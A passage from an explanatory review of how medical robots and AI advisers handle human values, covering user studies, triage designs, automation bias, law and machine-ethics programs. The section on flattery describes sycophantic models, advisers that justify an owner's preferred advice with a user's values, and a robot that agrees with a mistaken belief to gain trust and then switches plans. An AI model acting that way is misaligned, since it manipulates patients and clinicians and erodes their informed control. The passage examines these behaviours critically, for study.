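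People with stronger preferences between the competing values refused more often. The third of participants with the weakest preferences refused in 5% of choices about consulting and 16% of those about drafting, compared with 17% and 41% for the third with the strongest preferences. The analysis was exploratory, and the pattern was not significant for acting. The pattern is still awkward for designers of personalised advisers, because the people whose definite values give such an adviser the most to match may be the least inclined to use it.

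### Robots that talk about values

A robot can also mention values without matching anyone's. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes a robot more influential. The paper defines a value-aware robot as one that can understand human preferences and prioritize them in its decisions. The robots in the study only appeared to do this, because the researchers had scripted everything the robots said.

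Seventeen students and researchers at Ghent University each sat between two Furhat robots, which are robotic heads with projected faces. In each of 21 rounds, the participant saw a set of pictures and chose which of two words described it better. The experimenters had selected pictures that fitted both words about equally well. Each robot then announced its own choice, and the participant could keep or change the answer.

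In a separate task, the robots described pictures. The value-aware robot connected them with human experience. When shown a parent and child, for example, it talked about how wonderful it is to have someone to take care of you. The other robot said it liked the pastel colours. At the end, 82.4% of participants correctly identified which robot was more value-aware.

Participants did not follow the value-aware robot's answers significantly more often than the other robot's. They changed their answer in 2.83% of cases when only the value-aware robot disagreed with them, compared with 1.02% when only the other robot did (p = 0.352). But whenever one robot disagreed, the other had just supported the participant's answer. This support gave participants little reason to change their minds, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference between the robots.

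Participants looked at the value-aware robot slightly more than at the other robot, though they mostly looked at the screen. Pusceddu and colleagues suggest this could reflect an implicit preference. The difference was significant only while the value-aware robot was speaking (p = 0.044), and it would not be significant after correcting for testing three speakers separately. People may also look at a robot because it has said something odd. The researchers measured gaze during the descriptions and choices during the word task, so the results don't show that participants sought guidance from one robot and then ignored it.

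On a questionnaire, participants rated the value-aware robot as more loyal than the other robot (4.29 versus 3.82 out of 6), although it had agreed with them no more often. Its few remarks about human life apparently affected how loyal it seemed, but participants rated the two robots as equally caring, even though caring seems closer to what the remarks were about.

The number of robots that disagreed with the participants mattered much more than what the robots said about values. When both robots disagreed, participants changed their answer in 22.73% of cases and took longer to decide. A clinician who consults two machines might feel the same pressure, even if both run on the same language model and their agreement adds almost no evidence.

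### A robot that learns its user's priorities

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023) studied a robot whose recommendations depended on the user's priorities. In the study, 54 University of Michigan students searched a simulated town for gunmen. Before each of 40 sites, a system on a drone recommended either sending in an armoured robot first or going straight in. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds. Participants who went in without it lost health points if there was a gunman inside.

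The system represented a person's priorities by a single weight, w, between 0 and 1. It compared the two actions by their expected cost:

Cost = w × health lost + (1 − w) × time lost

Someone with a high w would use the armoured robot even when the threat was small. The system could estimate w from the participant's choices, using a method called inverse reinforcement learning. For example, if she sent in the armoured robot against the system's recommendation, the system raised its estimate of the weight she gave to health.

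Each participant completed three missions, each with a different version of the system. One version assumed that the participant shared its priorities. Another learned the participant's priorities but still based its recommendations on its own. The third learned the participant's priorities and adopted them.

In the first experiment, with 30 people, the system started with a good estimate of w from earlier participants. Adapting made no significant difference to trust, which averaged between 0.71 and 0.73 out of 1 for all three versions. Participants were less willing to rely on the version that adapted than on the one that never learned (3.70 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). Bhat and colleagues suggest that the small adjustments made the adapting version less predictable.

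In the second experiment, with 24 other people, the system started without any such estimate. This time the results strongly favoured adapting:

| Version of the system | Average trust (0 to 1) | Recommendations followed, out of 40 | Willingness to rely on it (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed shared priorities | 0.42 | 28.2 | 2.16 |
| Learned her priorities but kept its own | 0.45 | 28.7 | 2.38 |
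| Learned and adopted her priorities | 0.65 | 35.6 | 3.58 |

People trusted the system little more when it knew their priorities, unless it also acted on them. They also followed about 28 recommendations from versions they barely trusted, often presumably because they would have done the same anyway. Counting how often a nurse follows a robot's recommendations would therefore overstate how much she relies on it.

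Participants thought they performed better with the adaptive version and found it less frustrating. The researchers' score, which combined remaining health and time according to each person's stated preferences, did not improve significantly. With 24 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in the score, but the increase in trust was much easier to detect.

Trust may depend more on shared priorities when the stakes are higher. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) found in simulations that value alignment was important for trust when the overall risk of a task was high. The simulated users trusted the robot according to rules that programmers chose, so this result still needs to be tested with people.

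Bhat and colleagues give the medical example of a rehabilitation robot that has to balance a patient's tolerance of pain against long-term health. Their method would fit this case fairly well, because the robot could learn from which exercises a patient accepts or declines. But if a patient skips her exercises for a week because she is depressed, the robot could mistake this for a settled preference, adopt it, and stop asking her to do them.

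### Seeing values in a robot that hasn't shown any

People may assume that a robot has values before it has done anything to show them. In *Value Projection*, Marchesi, Ciupinska and colleagues (2024) described iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, in three ways that differed in what they told participants about its ability to make moral decisions. Participants tended to credit the robot with moral agency regardless of the description, probably because it looks human. When they were told nothing about this ability, they were less inclined to explain the robot's behaviour by beliefs and intentions.

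Marchesi and colleagues' finding suggests that a hospital can't rely on an accurate description of a humanoid robot to stop patients from treating it as a moral agent. It doesn't establish projection in the full sense, where people credit a robot with their own values, because someone can regard iCub as a moral agent and still think its morals are bad.

Patients may also not think to check whether a robot's values match theirs. Pusceddu and colleagues cite focus groups in which people were largely unaware that a robot's behaviour could conflict with their values, and so weren't worried about it. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) gives the example of a robot that puts social connection first, which conflicts with a person's autonomy. A care-home resident might like a sociable robot until it keeps urging her to join the others for lunch when she wants to be alone.

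In *From labs to living rooms*, participants reacted to iCub's decisions in 30 scenarios. They were most tolerant when it infringed on freedom, less tolerant when it infringed on privacy, and least tolerant when it violated social norms. This doesn't justify designing robots that restrict patients, because the survey about Annie found that people rejected physical restraint for every illness.

It is also unclear whether people make different moral choices on behalf of a robot than on behalf of a person. *When I Choose for You* (Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2025) so far reports only a baseline without a robot, in which 20 participants made choices on behalf of a human assistant. One dilemma was whether to tell a dying patient the truth.

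### Flattery and borrowed reasons

An adviser can earn a person's trust by sharing their values, but also by only pretending to share them. The simplest way to pretend is to agree with whatever the person thinks, which researchers call sycophancy when a language model does it. Park and colleagues cite research in which models agreed with users who were wrong, and in which agreement affected how people judged the advice. They also cite a *Science* article by Cheng, Lee and colleagues whose title states its conclusion, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

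Park and colleagues' participants most often chose an adviser that argued against the favoured decision, which suggests that agreement isn't the only way to please people. This is encouraging if it means people want to hear an alternative. But it also points to a less obvious kind of manipulation, in which a machine recommends whatever its owner wants and justifies it with the user's values.

The experiment shows how easy this is. One language model wrote all four replies to each dilemma and was told to argue without hedging and to leave out the merits of the other option. Some replies defended an option by appealing to the value that less naturally supports it, and another model rated these almost as persuasive as the rest (4.00 against 4.06 out of 5). The researchers had assigned both the recommendations and the reasons, so the reasons were not what led the model to recommend an option.

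A drug company could do the same with a reminder robot. The robot could tell a patient who values independence that the tablet will keep her out of a care home, and tell her neighbour that it will let him see his grandchildren grow up. Good doctors also explain treatment in terms of what a patient cares about, which is honest if the reason is true and the doctor would change the recommendation if it stopped being true. A hospital could test a robot for this by changing its information so that the tablet no longer prevents strokes. If the robot still recommends the tablet but gives another reason, it wasn't recommending the tablet for the first reason it gave.

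A robot could also agree with a patient now to gain influence later. Bhat and colleagues describe other researchers' planning method for cases where the user misunderstands the task and so thinks the best plan is wrong. While her trust is low, the robot follows a worse plan that she finds reassuring. Once her trust is high enough, it switches to the better plan. In a hospital, a robot might go along with a patient's mistaken belief about her diet so that she will accept an injection a week later. Even if she ended up healthier, she would have trusted the robot because it agreed with something it had calculated was wrong.

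People can sometimes notice when a machine doesn't act on their values. Bhat and colleagues' participants had little trust in the version that learned their priorities but ignored them, although it never claimed to share those priorities. They saw the result of every recommendation within seconds, 40 times in each mission. Feedback in medicine is seldom so quick. A patient who takes a tablet for ten years and doesn't have a stroke can't know whether the tablet prevented one, so a robot that only claimed to share her priorities could keep her trust for a long time.

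### What a medical test would need

Researchers could turn the tablet case into a test with patients who take a drug with unpleasant side effects. They would first ask each patient what she would do and why, because a questionnaire about general values may predict her decision badly. They would then randomly assign her one of four advisers, including one that shared neither her decision nor her reasons. Because each patient would see only one adviser, she couldn't favour it just for being the only one to recommend something different.

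Some of the advice should contain a medical error, such as a dose that is too high for someone with weak kidneys. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people examine its reasoning less closely. Researchers should therefore check whether patients and nurses miss the error more often when the adviser argues from their own values. To study false claims about values, researchers could have an adviser state a value in its first few recommendations and then act against it, and record how long people take to notice.

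Studies should include nurses as well as patients, because an adviser on a ward could follow the values of either. A nurse who puts safety first may distrust a robot programmed to follow a patient's wish for independence, even when it represents the patient accurately. Researchers would therefore have to record nurses' and patients' trust separately.

They would also need to measure more than trust. Each participant could say whether she would consult the adviser again, whether she would let it draft a message to the prescriber, and whether she would let it change the reminder schedule itself. A month later, she could say whether she still agreed with her decision, and researchers could count her remaining tablets to check whether she had kept to it.

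## Dividing triage decisions between clinicians and a machine

Park and colleagues' participants had to accept or refuse an adviser for a whole task, but a hospital can divide a task's decisions between a machine and clinicians. *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams* (2020) proposed describing such arrangements as team design patterns, which are reusable plans for who does what and who may overrule whom. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues reported what health professionals thought of three such patterns after trying them in a simulated pandemic. The machine was software on a screen, not a robot.

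The researchers wanted to know which pattern gives people meaningful human control, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons that has no agreed definition. A NATO research group's definition requires that people can make informed choices early enough to influence what a system does. Under a philosophical account, the system must respond to human moral reasons, and somebody who designed or uses it must properly understand the moral side of what it does. Van der Waa and colleagues propose measuring whether people feel in control, whether the team's decisions follow official guidelines, and whether those decisions match the person's own values. On this view, a clinician could have control without approving each decision, if she had instructed the machine well beforehand.

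### Three ways of sharing the work

Each participant played a doctor in an emergency unit and decided whether to send each patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. The screen showed the patient's symptoms, general fitness, age, profession and marital status. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited for a decision.

- **Advice.** The machine shows the patient's chances of survival under each option, recommends one and explains why. The clinician makes every decision.
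- **Allocation.** The clinician first answers a questionnaire about which patients should have priority. The machine then passes her the cases it identifies as morally sensitive and decides the others. She can take over any patient or hand one back.
- **Supervised autonomy.** The machine decides every case, using her questionnaire answers. She can watch and ask for explanations, but she can't overrule it. She can only change her answers for next time.

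The second and third machines followed a scoring rule. A patient got 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones. The questionnaire covered age, profession, gender and family situation. If the clinician gave a group priority, its members gained 0.25 points and everyone else lost 0.25. Patients with at least 2.5 points went to intensive care, those with at least 1.5 went to the ward, and the rest went home.

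Suppose a clinician gives priority to people under 60, medical staff, women and parents. A 35-year-old nurse with two children and average symptoms scores 3 and qualifies for intensive care. A childless retired bus driver of 70 with severe symptoms scores 2, so he goes to the ward. Each adjustment is small, but four together can reverse the order of medical need. A clinician who meant these priorities only as tie-breakers might be appalled.

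The machine also used a narrow test for moral sensitivity. It referred a decision to the clinician only when two patients had the same score and one bed was left. If two equally ill patients differ in a trait she chose to prioritize, their scores differ and the machine decides. Stating more priorities therefore means that fewer hard choices are referred to her.

### What the health professionals experienced

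Seven people took part in the Netherlands in November 2020. Four had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. Each triaged 16 patients alone, then 16 more under each design, always in the same order. They thought aloud, and the researchers used short questionnaires to start interviews. With so few people and a fixed order, the study can describe how the designs felt but can't reliably measure the differences between them. Participants rated the task's realism at about 76 out of 100.

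The clinicians felt most in control when the machine only advised. They believed that their decisions followed the guidelines and their own values, and most ranked this design first. But when the advice contradicted their first opinion, many changed their decision. They took the advice to represent what doctors in general would do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". The researchers had built the advice from the choices of ten people with no medical expertise, who had judged the same kind of patients on the assumption that beds were unlimited. Clinicians' feeling of control is therefore weak evidence that they are in control.

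Under allocation, participants liked the faster pace and valued being able to overrule the machine. Most struggled to keep track, because each bed the machine filled left one fewer for their own patients. Others relied on the machine and were glad of the extra time. One deliberately left patients to it so that they would get care sooner. Participants' average rating of how responsible they felt for patients fell from 4.58 out of 5 with advice to 4.16 with allocation, although one participant missed the allocation round because of technical problems.

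All seven were uncomfortable with supervised autonomy. Some recognised their own values in the machine's choices, but nobody felt that answering the questionnaire had given them control. A medic using software matched to her own priorities could likewise approve of its choices and still feel that they aren't hers.

The machine could explain how confident it was, which facts about the patient had influenced it, and why it preferred one option to another. Participants said afterwards that the explanations were useful, but they seldom read them during the task. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." They most often asked for an explanation when the machine disagreed with them. This saves time, but mistakes that the clinician and the machine both make go unexamined.

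### Later tests

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) used the same simulated hospital to test whether the three parts of meaningful control could be measured. They recruited 21 people without medical training and varied the order of the designs. In the middle design, the participant and the machine divided the patients between them. A medical expert judged which decisions followed a simplified version of the Dutch guidelines for hospitals that have run out of beds.

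This time the designs made no significant difference to how much control people felt, though a study with a sample of 21 could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers suspect that participants answered one of the questions by thinking only of their own decisions, not the machine's. The designs did affect compliance with the guidelines, which was highest when people and the machine divided the patients and next highest when the machine advised. The autonomous machine did no better than people working alone. Overall, only 54% of decisions complied, largely because the beds ran out.

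Some participants broke the guidelines for one patient to follow them better overall. For example, they sent a severely ill but otherwise fit patient to the ward to keep an intensive care bed for someone sicker. The machine couldn't adapt to such changes of plan, which may be one reason it did worse alone.

For the third measure, Van den Bosch and colleagues compared each decision with what the participant had said about age, gender, marital status and profession, and found no relationship under any design. They conclude that their questionnaire probably failed to capture people's values. If so, supervised autonomy has a serious weakness, because clinicians influence its decisions only through such a questionnaire.

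Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) studied allocation outside medicine in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, where 72 people supervised machines in simulated fires. For each decision, such as whether to send firefighters in for a critically injured victim, the machines predicted how morally sensitive it was. They made the less sensitive decisions themselves and passed the rest to the supervisor. The predictions came from a survey in which 54 people had rated similar situations, so those people's sense of what counts as a moral question determined which decisions reached the supervisor.

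When the machine kept fewer decisions for itself, participants had more moral trust in it, agreed with it more, and had more control over it. They took decisions back more often when the machine described the possible consequences, especially in more sensitive situations. A doctor might therefore be more likely to step in if she is told that the patient she leaves to the machine may lose the last bed than if she is given a list of the factors behind the allocation.

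### When the last word is not control

Many proposals for medical AI leave the final decision to a clinician. The story about an AI doctor giving orders to a robot nurse has no human in the chain of command. A hospital can get nearly the same result with a clinician in the chain if she has no realistic chance to disagree.

Lack of time is the simplest reason a doctor might rely too much on a machine's judgement. A doctor who has to approve 40 recommendations in an hour has 90 seconds for each, including the time to read the patient's notes. Van der Waa and colleagues told their participants to be critical and told them they were responsible for what the machine did, but under time pressure some still relied more on its judgement than on their own.

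They may also have shown automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. In a commission error, a clinician follows bad advice despite evidence against it, for example by sending a breathless patient home. In an omission error, she fails to act because the machine didn't prompt her, for example by not rechecking a patient in the waiting room.

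A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion*, describes a study in which radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were also misled, with their accuracy falling from 82.3% to 45.5%. The study had only 27 readers, and its simulated system made more mistakes than a hospital would probably tolerate, so the drop may not be as large in practice.

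Studies of other diagnoses had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that correct AI advice greatly improved the decisions of 223 health professionals in a simulation, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without advice. The review also reports that explanations don't reliably prevent this and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), suggestions from language models helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

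In all of these tasks, a later test can reveal the correct answer. But no scan can show a doctor that a machine's advice led her to give the last bed to a patient who was the wrong choice by her own standards. The closest evidence comes from *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a Radboud University thesis that also used pandemic triage. Participants who worked with a biased adviser that gave no explanations failed to correct for its bias in their decisions.

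The form of the advice also affects who makes the decision. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that when a tool offers one output for a person to accept or reject, the tool effectively makes the choice. They would rather it help earlier, by working out the goals, options and criteria with the person. Jaishankar (2020), in *Interaction Design Patterns for Social Robot Assistance of Moral Decisions in Healthcare*, proposed a robot that makes a doctor reflect before deciding about resuscitation. It protests in words, or in words and gestures, but the doctor still decides. This could slow down a hasty choice, but a robot that acts distressed at one option also presses the doctor towards the other.

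Supervised autonomy creates a different problem, because a hospital could name a doctor as supervisor and hold her answerable for choices she had no power to stop. Van der Waa and colleagues found that people felt least responsible in this position, and several saw little reason to keep watching. Naming a supervisor may therefore address the hospital's legal concerns without protecting patients.

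### When a less aligned machine is the better delegate

Clinicians still need not keep every decision. A machine that shares fewer of a clinician's priorities can be the better delegate if it is more accurate, and *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* sets out formally when this is true. The answer depends on the machine's alignment, accuracy and reach (the actions it can take and the problems it will encounter).

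The account first asks when a person should be willing to hand over any decision whatever. If she and the machine have the same values, the answer is a condition called total trust:

E_person[X | E_machine(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t

For a clinician to defer to the machine on every decision, whenever she learns that its expected value for an outcome is at least some amount, her own must be at least that amount too. If their values may differ, the condition is stricter. Once she learns the machine's probabilities and values, she must rank the available actions in the same order as it does. Hardly any machine would meet this stricter condition, which is an argument against handing over a whole ward.

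Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. The person estimates how often she and the machine would each choose wrongly by her own values, and how bad each mistake would be. If both would face the same cases, she should delegate when the machine's expected loss is no greater than hers. If the machine would face different cases because of its reach, the proposed score subtracts its expected gains from its expected losses. This score counts a missed benefit twice, as a loss and as the absence of a gain, so it can favour a delegate with a lower expected payoff. The example below avoids the problem by counting good choices.

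In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a clinician has 100 decisions to make about intensive care beds. In some, one patient would benefit more, and this would be clear to her if she had time to study both. In the others, the patients are medically equal and she chooses by her values. A choice is good if she would make it herself with full information and enough time.

| Who decides | Good choices when facts decide | Good choices when values decide | Ordinary month (90 factual, 10 value cases) | Pandemic (30 factual, 70 value cases) |
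|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician in a hurry | 75% | 100% | 77.5 | 92.5 |
| Better-aligned machine | 80% | 95% | 81.5 | 90.5 |
| More accurate machine | 90% | 60% | 87 | 69 |
| Accurate machine takes factual cases, clinician takes the rest | 90% | 100% | 91 | 97 |

In the ordinary month, the more accurate machine makes 87 good choices and the better-aligned machine makes 81.5, because the latter's closer match to her values matters in only ten cases. In the pandemic, the better-aligned machine does much better than the more accurate one, though she would do slightly better still by deciding herself. The two machines do equally well when about 78% of the cases are factual.

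The table gives all mistakes equal weight. If factual mistakes lead to deaths and mismatched values don't, factual mistakes should count for more. In the pandemic, a factual mistake would have to count about eight times as much as a mismatch in values before the more accurate machine became the better choice.

The answer can change again depending on what the machine can see and do. Suppose the more accurate machine can see empty beds in other hospitals and finds a second bed in 60 of the 70 value cases, so that nobody has to choose between the patients. It would then make 93 good choices in the pandemic, more than either the other machine or the clinician working alone. But a machine that can do more can also make worse mistakes, for instance if it can discharge patients to free a bed.

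The allocation design, which divides the cases between the clinician and the machine, does best in both months. This result assumes that the machine can distinguish factual cases from moral ones, and that the clinician doesn't spend her time checking the machine's cases. The simulations cast doubt on both assumptions.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. The provider must enable the overseer to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

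These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

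A robot that is a medical device falls under Article 14 of the EU AI Act if the AI is the device itself or a safety component, and if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Many low-risk devices don't need this assessment, and a robot that carries linen isn't normally a medical device. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through device law, so these duties may change. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, which would include triage software built solely for the battlefield.

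Supervised autonomy, as the researchers built it, would be hard to reconcile with Article 14 because the supervisor couldn't reverse a decision. The advice design would comply much more easily, although the professionals who used it often deferred to the machine. Warning clinicians about automation bias helps them meet the legal standard but doesn't give them time to check the machine's advice.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to any robot or program that processes patients' personal data, whether or not it is a medical device. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for explicit consent, some contracts and decisions that a law authorises, with tighter limits when the decision uses health data. European regulators' guidance says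 that a token human check doesn't take a decision outside the rule, and that the person checking must have the authority and competence to change the result.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company that only calculates credit scores can itself be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR if lenders draw strongly on those scores. By the same reasoning, a triage score that doctors almost always follow might count as an automated decision, even if a doctor signs off on it.

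Several U.S. states reserve some decisions for licensed professionals. When a health insurer in California reviews a claim, a physician or another qualified professional must decide whether the treatment is medically necessary, and AI may not deny, delay or change care on that ground. Texas bars automated systems from making such denials, even in part. Illinois forbids AI to make independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy or to conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. That law could apply to a talking robot, whether or not it is a medical device. The California and Texas rules concern insurance reviews, so they wouldn't stop a hospital robot from recommending who gets a bed.

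A new EU directive on liability for defective products covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts may presume some of this in technically complex cases. The directive leaves national negligence law in place, so a patient could also sue the doctor who approved the machine's recommendation. If the hospital had given the doctor 90 seconds to check it, the court would have to decide whether a competent doctor could have found the error in that time.

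## Machines that apply the principles of medical ethics

If a machine sorts patients by one clinician's answers to a questionnaire, a patient's treatment can depend on who is on duty. Several research groups have tried to avoid this by building machines that apply the profession's standards, usually the principles of autonomy, beneficence and non-maleficence. The researchers have to express each principle in a form that a computer can compare with the others, and decide which one takes priority when they conflict.

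### A rule learned from four cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, began with a single dilemma, whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. With Chris Armen they built MedEthEx (2006), a program that prompts the worker for details of the case. It then recommends one of the two actions and gives a justification, but the worker makes the decision.

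Anderson and Anderson (2007) explain in *Machine Ethics* that the program compares the actions by scoring each one from −2 (a severe violation) to +2 on each of the three principles. Justice doesn't come into the dilemma, which concerns only one patient. A refusal counts as fully autonomous if the patient means it, understands the consequences and is free enough from outside pressure and from internal constraints such as pain, the effects of medication and irrational fears.

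Suppose a man refuses an antibiotic because he has an irrational fear of medicines, and he will probably die of his infection without it. The scores might look like this:

| Action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Difference | +4 | +4 | −2 |

Trying again lowers the autonomy score by only one point because it involves another conversation rather than force. Accepting the refusal adds only one point because the man's fear makes his decision less than fully autonomous.

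The program checks the differences against a rule it learned from examples, which is to challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any violation of non-maleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. Accepting this refusal would involve both, so the program recommends trying again. If the man refused because of a religious conviction he had held for decades, accepting would score +2 for autonomy, and the program would recommend accepting the refusal even though he would probably die.

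The program learned the rule by inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical formula that fits a set of examples. On this scale the dilemma has 18 possible cases. The researchers gave the program four of these cases with the right action marked. They also gave it the same four with the actions reversed, as examples of wrong answers. The program started from the formula that any action is preferable to any other, which fits both right and wrong answers. It then added minimum differences for each duty until the formula fitted all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The resulting rule gave the expected answer in the other 14 cases.

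All 18 cases come from the same small grid, and the expected answers come from one book, *Deciding for Others* by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. Anderson, Anderson and Armen assumed that bioethicists agree with those answers. The perfect score therefore shows that the rule reproduces the book's answers to one dilemma.

The program's recommendation is less clear for the woman whose tablet makes her dizzy. Dizziness is an effect of the medication, so it could count as an internal constraint, but it is also a good reason to refuse. The health worker has to decide whether her refusal is fully autonomous, which is the hardest moral question in the case, and enter the answer in the form. If the worker enters the refusal as fully autonomous, the program recommends accepting it. If not, and the missed dose would harm her, it recommends trying again.

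### A medication reminder on a robot

In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) describe giving the rule to Nao, a small humanoid robot that can walk to a patient, bring the medicine, talk to the patient and e-mail an overseer, usually a doctor. Nao is a decider because it chooses, without asking anyone, when to remind the patient, when to accept a refusal and when to report one. In adapting the rule, the researchers treated reporting as the counterpart of trying again.

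For each medicine, the doctor enters:

- the time to take it
- the greatest harm that could come from missing it
- how many hours that harm would take to occur
- the greatest good it could do
- how many hours it would take to lose that benefit

The robot uses these inputs to calculate how the duties change with time. As the harm from a missed dose grows, the scores for reminding and reporting rise, and the scores for doing nothing fall. The robot reminds the patient when its rule favors that over staying silent. It reports only when the patient has ignored a reminder and could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

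The numbers in this example are invented. A dose is due at 10:00, and the doctor has entered a maximum harm of 2 after eight hours, so the harm level rises by 0.25 an hour. Suppose the robot repeats the reminder when the level reaches 0.5 and reports when it reaches 1.

| Time | Harm level | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 0 | Brings the tablet and reminds the patient, who refuses |
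| 11:00 | 0.25 | Waits |
| 12:00 | 0.5 | Reminds her again, and she refuses again |
| 13:00 | 0.75 | Waits |
| 14:00 | 1 | E-mails the doctor |

If the doctor had entered four hours instead of eight, the robot would have sent the e-mail at noon. With a maximum harm of 1 over eight hours, it would have waited until 18:00. For a medicine that only makes the patient slightly more comfortable, it would never report a refusal. The robot is a sensible improvement on a device that reports every missed dose, but its decisions depend on the doctor's estimates. Real harm may also rise suddenly instead of steadily, and none of the five inputs covers doses missed earlier in the week or the patient's reason for refusing.

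The 2010 version of the rule, for the robot, also drops the condition that a patient's refusal be less than fully autonomous. The robot should challenge her decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect her welfare, although the article assumes that she is a competent adult. MedEthEx would advise a nurse to accept a competent adult's fully autonomous refusal, but Nao would report the same refusal to the patient's doctor once the harm was great enough. The patient might accept this from a robot that only passes on information, but she has no say in its settings.

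The Andersons later developed GenEth, software that learns rules for other dilemmas through dialogue with ethicists. *GENETH* bases these rules on a "revisable consensus of ethicists", so a rule can change when the experts change their minds. In a test with 140 questions, ethicists agreed with the system's judgement on 123, or about 88%. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) applied the approach to eldercare with a simulated and a real robot.

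Slides on the website of Internet2 (2017), a US network consortium for universities, show how a robot of this kind compares six actions by scoring them on seven duties. When a reminder is due, reminding the patient scores +1 for honouring commitments and −1 for keeping the robot ready for use. Recharging scores −1 for commitments and +1 for readiness. Notifying someone scores −2 for autonomy, and warning the patient scores −1. Under the learned principle, the robot reminds the patient.

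### METHAD and the weighing of clinical factors

MedEthEx handles one kind of refusal, but clinical ethics committees see many kinds of dispute. In 2022 Meier, Hein and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich presented a program with a wider range. Their paper, *METHAD*, describes it as an algorithm that advises on moral dilemmas in medical institutions. It recommends whether to start, continue or withdraw a medical intervention.

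METHAD uses a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which each node stands for a factor or an ethical concept and each link has a weight. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2025 review, the factors include the likely good and bad effects of the intervention, the patient's age and capacity to decide, and any applicable advance directive. They also include how willing the patient is to take risks and whether she cares more about length or quality of life. These factors feed into the concepts of beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy. METHAD's developers left out justice to keep health policy out of the advice.

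A much smaller network shows how the calculation works. Suppose an operation has an expected benefit of 0.7 and an expected harm of 0.4, on scales from 0 to 1. The link from benefit to the recommendation has a weight of +0.8, the link from harm −0.6, and the link from a patient's refusal −0.9. If the patient hasn't refused, the total is:

0.8 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.32

A standard function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns this total into a value between 0 and 1, here 0.58, slightly in favour of operating. A refusal lowers the total to −0.58 and the value to 0.36, which is against operating. All these numbers are invented. In a larger map the nodes also influence one another, so the computer repeats the calculation until the values settle.

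METHAD's weights come from training on 69 difficult cases that had gone before clinical ethics committees and appeared in the medical ethics literature. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's recommendations closer to the published solutions. Agreement with those solutions shows that the network can reproduce ethicists' conclusions, but testing it on cases from hospitals that contributed nothing to the training set would be more informative. With only 69 cases, a handful may also determine the weight of an uncommon factor. If three of them involved a patient who had changed her mind since writing an advance directive, those three would largely determine how the program treats all such patients.

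Meier and Hein (2023), in *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, call METHAD the first algorithm to advise on a range of ethical dilemmas in medicine, and note that hospitals have not handed ethical decisions over to machines. A clinician who consults METHAD still makes the decision. She can examine the factors behind a recommendation and see, for example, that harm had a weight of −0.6, but not why it should count that much.

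### A robot that interrupts patients and caregivers

Parkinson's disease can stiffen the muscles of the face, so a patient who is enjoying a conversation may look bored or hostile. Ronald Arkin explains in *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson’s Disease using Robot co-Mediators* that this "facial masking" damages the patient's relationship with caregivers. His group at Georgia Tech worked on a robot that would watch for a mismatch between how the patient and caregiver feel and how they seem to each other.

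*An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) presents the part of the robot that determines when it steps in. This governor applies rules intended to protect the dignity of both the patient and the caregiver. Arkin first developed the ethical architecture for the military, where a governor restrains the machine's own actions. The care robot instead responds to what people do. It speaks when one of them breaks a rule, then leaves them to decide what to do next.

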